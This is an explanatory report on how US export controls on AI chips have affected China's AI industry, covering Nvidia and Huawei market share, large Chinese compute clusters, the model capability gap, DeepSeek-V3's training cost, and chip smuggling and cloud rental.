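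China began to allow limited purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips in mid-2026. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought the aim was to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" without giving up on self-reliance. ByteDance and Tencent, two of China's largest technology companies, had each received about 10,000 H200s by 19 August, according to *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Reuters, 2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) explains that American licences reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000, but most had to stay outside mainland China. As in 2024, officials were making exceptions for companies that needed foreign chips, but now companies had to ask first.

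### Market share in 2026

According to IDC figures reported by TechNode, Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell to 34% in the first half of 2026, and its shipments fell 44% from a year earlier to 678,000 accelerators. Huawei had 28% of the market, with 572,000 shipped, and Cambricon had 5%, with about 100,000. Nvidia's shipments fell by about 530,000, while Huawei's rose by at most 270,000, or about half that amount. Other Chinese companies also grew, and nine of the 11 that IDC tracks increased their shipments.

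Huawei's Eric Xu said in September that Ascend chips were already outselling Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). IDC's figures do not support this for the first half of the year, though Huawei may have overtaken Nvidia since. Shipment figures also count weak and strong chips equally. In July, Li's *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (2026) reported that Chinese chips had over half the market but that Nvidia still led in training the most advanced models.

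China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026) attributes Nvidia's decline to American restrictions, China's promotion of its own chips and the need for Chinese import approval. MIIT contributed to the promotion of Chinese chips. But Nvidia's sales in China grew while the main pressure was informal guidance, and fell after the American licence requirement and the stricter Chinese measures of 2025, which suggests that the guidance under Jin had much less effect than those later decisions. Huawei and its suppliers also had to produce chips that customers could use. Huawei had launched its first Ascend training chip in 2019, three years before Jin became minister.

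### A cluster of 100,000 Chinese accelerators

On 10 July 2026 Sugon announced that the Sugon 8000, a cluster of 100,000 AI accelerators, was in use. Sugon, also known as Dawning, was among the companies MIIT called to its emergency meetings in October 2022. The chips, storage and network were all Chinese designs, according to the Xinhua report *我国全国产十万卡AI超集群落成* (毛 and 梁, 2026). Chinese designs may still depend on foreign manufacturing or memory, so the announcement is better evidence of progress in building large systems than of a fully Chinese supply chain.

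The cluster can handle both scientific simulations and AI training. The company's announcement, *曙光8000正式落成，国产AI基础设施正式迈入十万卡时代* (2026), names Hygon, a Chinese chip designer, as a supplier and reports that more than 70 applications had run on 10,000 accelerators at once. This does not show that anyone had trained a single model on all 100,000 accelerators.

Other companies were building on a similar scale. The AI developer Z.ai reportedly completed a one-gigawatt data centre that uses only Chinese chips (Hsiao, *China's Z.ai reportedly powers up 1GW data center*, 2026). In September, JD Cloud and the chip designer Moore Threads announced plans for a 100,000-chip cluster (Global Times, *Chinese firms plan to build 100,000-GPU AI cluster*, 2026).

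MIIT deserves only indirect credit for the Sugon cluster. Its 2023 plan encouraged larger AI data centres, trials of Chinese processors and links between computing centres. But Sugon built the system, Hygon supplied chips for it, and the national supercomputing network that connects it to users began in 2023 as a project of the science ministry.

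## Did the controls slow or speed up China's most advanced AI?

The controls have probably slowed China's most advanced AI, though nobody has a reliable estimate of how much. They have also brought Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Both can be true because the debate involves three separate questions that people often merge: whether China makes better chips, whether its best models are closer to the frontier, and whether it has enough computing power to run AI for many users.

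### How far behind is China?

The gap is widest in chips. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, projects that Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much AI computing power as Huawei in 2026. By 2028, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory and to get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, which would widen the gap to about 100 times. Huawei could therefore improve its chips every year and still fall further behind Nvidia in output.

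China as a whole is closer to the United States in computing power, because it also uses foreign chips. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The consultancy Rhodium Group estimates in *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) that the chips installed in the United States have about six times all the computing power available to Chinese firms. The gap between individual data centres is wider. Huawei's site at Horinger, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the capacity of the largest American one, according to Cottier and Bye's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026).

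The gap between models is much smaller. On Epoch AI's index of capabilities, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In May 2026 the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, put DeepSeek V4, the strongest Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and the best of which are Chinese, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI.

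Some estimates use percentages, which make the gap look smaller. Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7%, as Caixin Global (2026) reported. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Gaining a few points on a test can take a few weeks or a year, so these figures can't be converted into months.

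The gap also depends on the task. Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot released in July 2026, beat the leading American models in tests of building web pages, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, British and American government testers reported much weaker results for hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Even on 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on only 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

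### The case that the controls slowed China

A developer with fewer chips must train smaller models or take longer to train them, and it can try fewer ideas. Some of the best evidence that this has held China back comes from Chinese developers, who gain little by admitting it.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that money had never been his company's problem, but that the embargo on high-end chips was. He also estimated that Chinese developers needed about four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result, because their training methods and data were less efficient. In its December 2025 report on its V3.2 model, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower general knowledge to less training computation.

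Switching to Chinese chips has been difficult. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, met persistent technical problems and returned to Nvidia's for training. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, found that developers had used Chinese chips to train only two of the models it counted as developed entirely in China. But *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, describes Chinese chips as already running popular models and starting to train them. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, though Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is plausible.

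The controls may have affected running models even more than training them. Biden administration officials estimated that losing Nvidia's H20 would make it three to six times as expensive for Chinese companies to run advanced models. Nobody has seen the full effect, because companies had stockpiled H20s and Washington relented after three months.

There are other signs of a shortage. DeepSeek stopped selling new credit to business users for almost three weeks in February 2025 because it lacked server capacity, although demand had just risen so fast that any company might have struggled to meet it. Justin Lin, who then led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote enormous amounts to research. A shortage of chips for serving users can therefore also slow the development of new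 models.

Chinese models are nevertheless cheap to use. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 more cost-efficient than GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, on five of seven benchmarks. But this comparison does not measure how many users DeepSeek could serve, and a company short of chips can still set low prices.

Several supporters of the controls have a stake in the outcome. Anthropic, which wants them tightened, competes with Chinese companies that give their models away. Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), worked on technology policy in the Biden White House. CFR has calculated that exporting three million H200s to China in one year would give it more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029, but actual shipments have been tiny by comparison.

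### What did DeepSeek-V3 cost?

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, and people on both sides of the debate still cite it. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the cost of training as 2.788 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s:

2,788,000 chip-hours × $2 an hour = $5,576,000

With every chip running constantly, this comes to 57 days. The $2 is an assumed rental price.

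The $5.6 million covers only V3's final training run. The "DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report" says that it excludes earlier research and test runs. It also leaves out salaries, the cost of acquiring data, and the development of R1, another DeepSeek model, whose reasoning DeepSeek used to improve V3. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, so the final run probably used around 4% of them.

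V3 was still very efficient. DeepSeek reported results comparable to those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an American model released six months earlier. Epoch AI's estimates, which are speculative for the American model, imply that V3 needed about an eighth of the computation. One reason is that V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each piece of text.

The controls may have prompted some of DeepSeek's work on efficiency. Nvidia had given the H800 slower links than the H100 because of the first American rule. DeepSeek's engineers arranged the training so that chips exchanged data while calculating, and set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication. This supports the view that restrictions encourage efficiency, but large clusters with fast links also lose time to communication, and DeepSeek had already developed some of V3's other savings for its previous model.

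The H800 also performs AI calculations as fast as the H100. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s after the October 2023 rule, but Chinese companies had been able to buy that type of chip legally before the rule. V3 is therefore not evidence that China could do without American chips, that restricting the H800 from the start would have failed, or that the later rules worked.

### The case that the controls sped China up

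Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and the best-known critic of the controls, called them a failure in May 2025 and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. He told the Senate in December 2026 that America is best served "when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology" (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, defended renewed H20 sales on similar grounds in July 2025, saying he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology.

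Huang argues that companies that cannot buy from Nvidia have to buy from Huawei, whose engineers then learn from their complaints. Developers also adapt their programs to Huawei's chips, he says, which makes it harder for Nvidia to win them back. The growth of Chinese chipmakers supports his argument, although China's own import restrictions and pressure on buyers also contributed to that growth.

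Lost sales could also leave Nvidia with less money for research. China supplied about 13% of its revenue in the year to January 2025. But Nvidia's total revenue rose by about two-thirds the following year, despite the H20 restriction, so there is little sign yet that it has less to spend. Huang has a commercial interest in selling to China, but he may still be right about the effects of restricting those sales.

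A shortage of chips might also make developers more inventive. Bloomberg Intelligence contrasts a leaner Chinese approach with that of American companies, which use plentiful Nvidia chips to maximize performance. DW, the German broadcaster, links the curbs to Chinese companies' focus on open models built with "good enough" technology. But Chinese developers publish many of their methods, so American companies can use them too, and on far more chips.

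Two Rhodium Group scenarios help test Huang's argument. In one, the United States lets Chinese companies rent its chips through American cloud providers. In the other, it enforces strict controls on renting, smuggling and H200 sales. The table gives the American lead in computing power in 2030 in each.

| US policy | China struggles to make more chips | China succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms rent US chips | 5 times | 3 times |
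| Strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls leave China further behind in either column. Even if Huang is right and the controls cause China's chipmakers to succeed where they would otherwise have struggled, the American lead in 2030 would be fivefold under both policies, although China would depend less on American chips from then on.

### Was April 2018 the turning point?

China's drive for self-reliance is older than the controls on AI chips. CSIS's *China’s New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War* argues that the decisive moment was April 2018, when the United States stopped the telecoms company ZTE from buying American chips. ZTE had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran. Its production stopped, and it was close to bankruptcy until President Trump intervened at Xi Jinping's request.

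China's policy changed soon afterwards. A science ministry newspaper published a series on 35 technologies that foreigners could cut off, seven of them directly related to chips. That November, Xi said other countries' protectionism was forcing China towards self-reliance. The state put another $35 billion into its chip fund in 2019, and companies stockpiled chips and tools in case of further restrictions. A senior American official told CSIS that, on a scale of one to ten, China's efforts to remove American technology were "already an eleven" before October 2022.

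This is strong evidence that the 2022 controls did not start the drive for self-reliance. It is weaker evidence against the idea that export controls encourage self-reliance, because the ZTE ban was also an export control. CSIS also names the later American sanctions on Huawei as an influence. China already wanted to replace imports before these measures. It set up the chip fund in 2014 and published targets for domestic production in 2015.

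However, official ambition was not enough to make companies buy Chinese accelerators. Epoch AI estimates that about one million Nvidia chips were legally delivered to China in 2024, six years after the ZTE ban. The AI chip controls may have affected what Chinese companies were willing to buy more than what Beijing wanted.

### Smuggled, stockpiled and rented chips

China never faced a complete ban, so the effect of one is hard to judge. Companies stockpiled chips before each new rule, then bought the versions Nvidia designed to comply with it. They also obtained restricted chips illegally.

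On 3 December 2026, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). It was his first acknowledgement of chip smuggling involving China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). In July 2025, after the Financial Times found $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips on sale in China, the company had said it had "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*.

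Senators also asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting them to China. Huang did not give a number, according to McGuire's *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026). In his written statement, Huang said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips.

The best estimates of chip smuggling into China have wide ranges. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that the total through 2025 was equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. Documented cases alone come to almost 300,000. Trade records also point to smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according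 to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*.

Chinese companies can also train models abroad without importing anything. ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, put their access to foreign cloud computing in 2026 at the equivalent of one million H100s. That is about half the computing power that Epoch AI's smuggling figures imply China had at home at the end of 2025. Most of this cloud rental was legal until November 2026.

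Chinese developers can benefit from American models as well as American chips, through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) therefore separate China's homegrown capabilities from those it gets from the United States, including through distillation and smuggled chips. A Chinese model that is only a few months behind does not necessarily show that China could have built it alone.

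### What would have happened without the controls?

The effect of the controls is the difference between how China's AI developed and how it would have developed without them, which the gap between today's American and Chinese models does not show. Without the controls, Chinese companies would have bought more Nvidia chips, and Huawei would have had fewer customers. American companies might also have had to wait longer for chips, because Nvidia could not meet demand in 2023 and 2024.

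Supporters of the controls can argue that the developers of DeepSeek and Kimi stayed close to their American rivals partly because American chips still leaked into China. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate makes this argument credible. But attributing every Chinese success to leaks would be too simple, and the leaks are also evidence of how well the controls work in practice.

Huang's side can reply that a tighter ban would send more money to Huawei, and that the benefits to China would take years to appear. This is plausible for chips, but the extra money would not solve Huawei's immediate problem. Huawei is held back more by shortages of memory and advanced manufacturing capacity than by a lack of customers, and the United States restricts the tools needed to make memory and advanced chips.

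A better test of the controls began on 16 November 2026, when the United States banned Chinese companies from renting large quantities of restricted chips abroad. It also began requiring licences to export AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries, McGuire explains. Chinese models may now fall up to nine months behind, according to *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026). But American AI companies are also trying to stop distillation, so if the gap widens in 2027, it will be unclear how much of the change came from chips.
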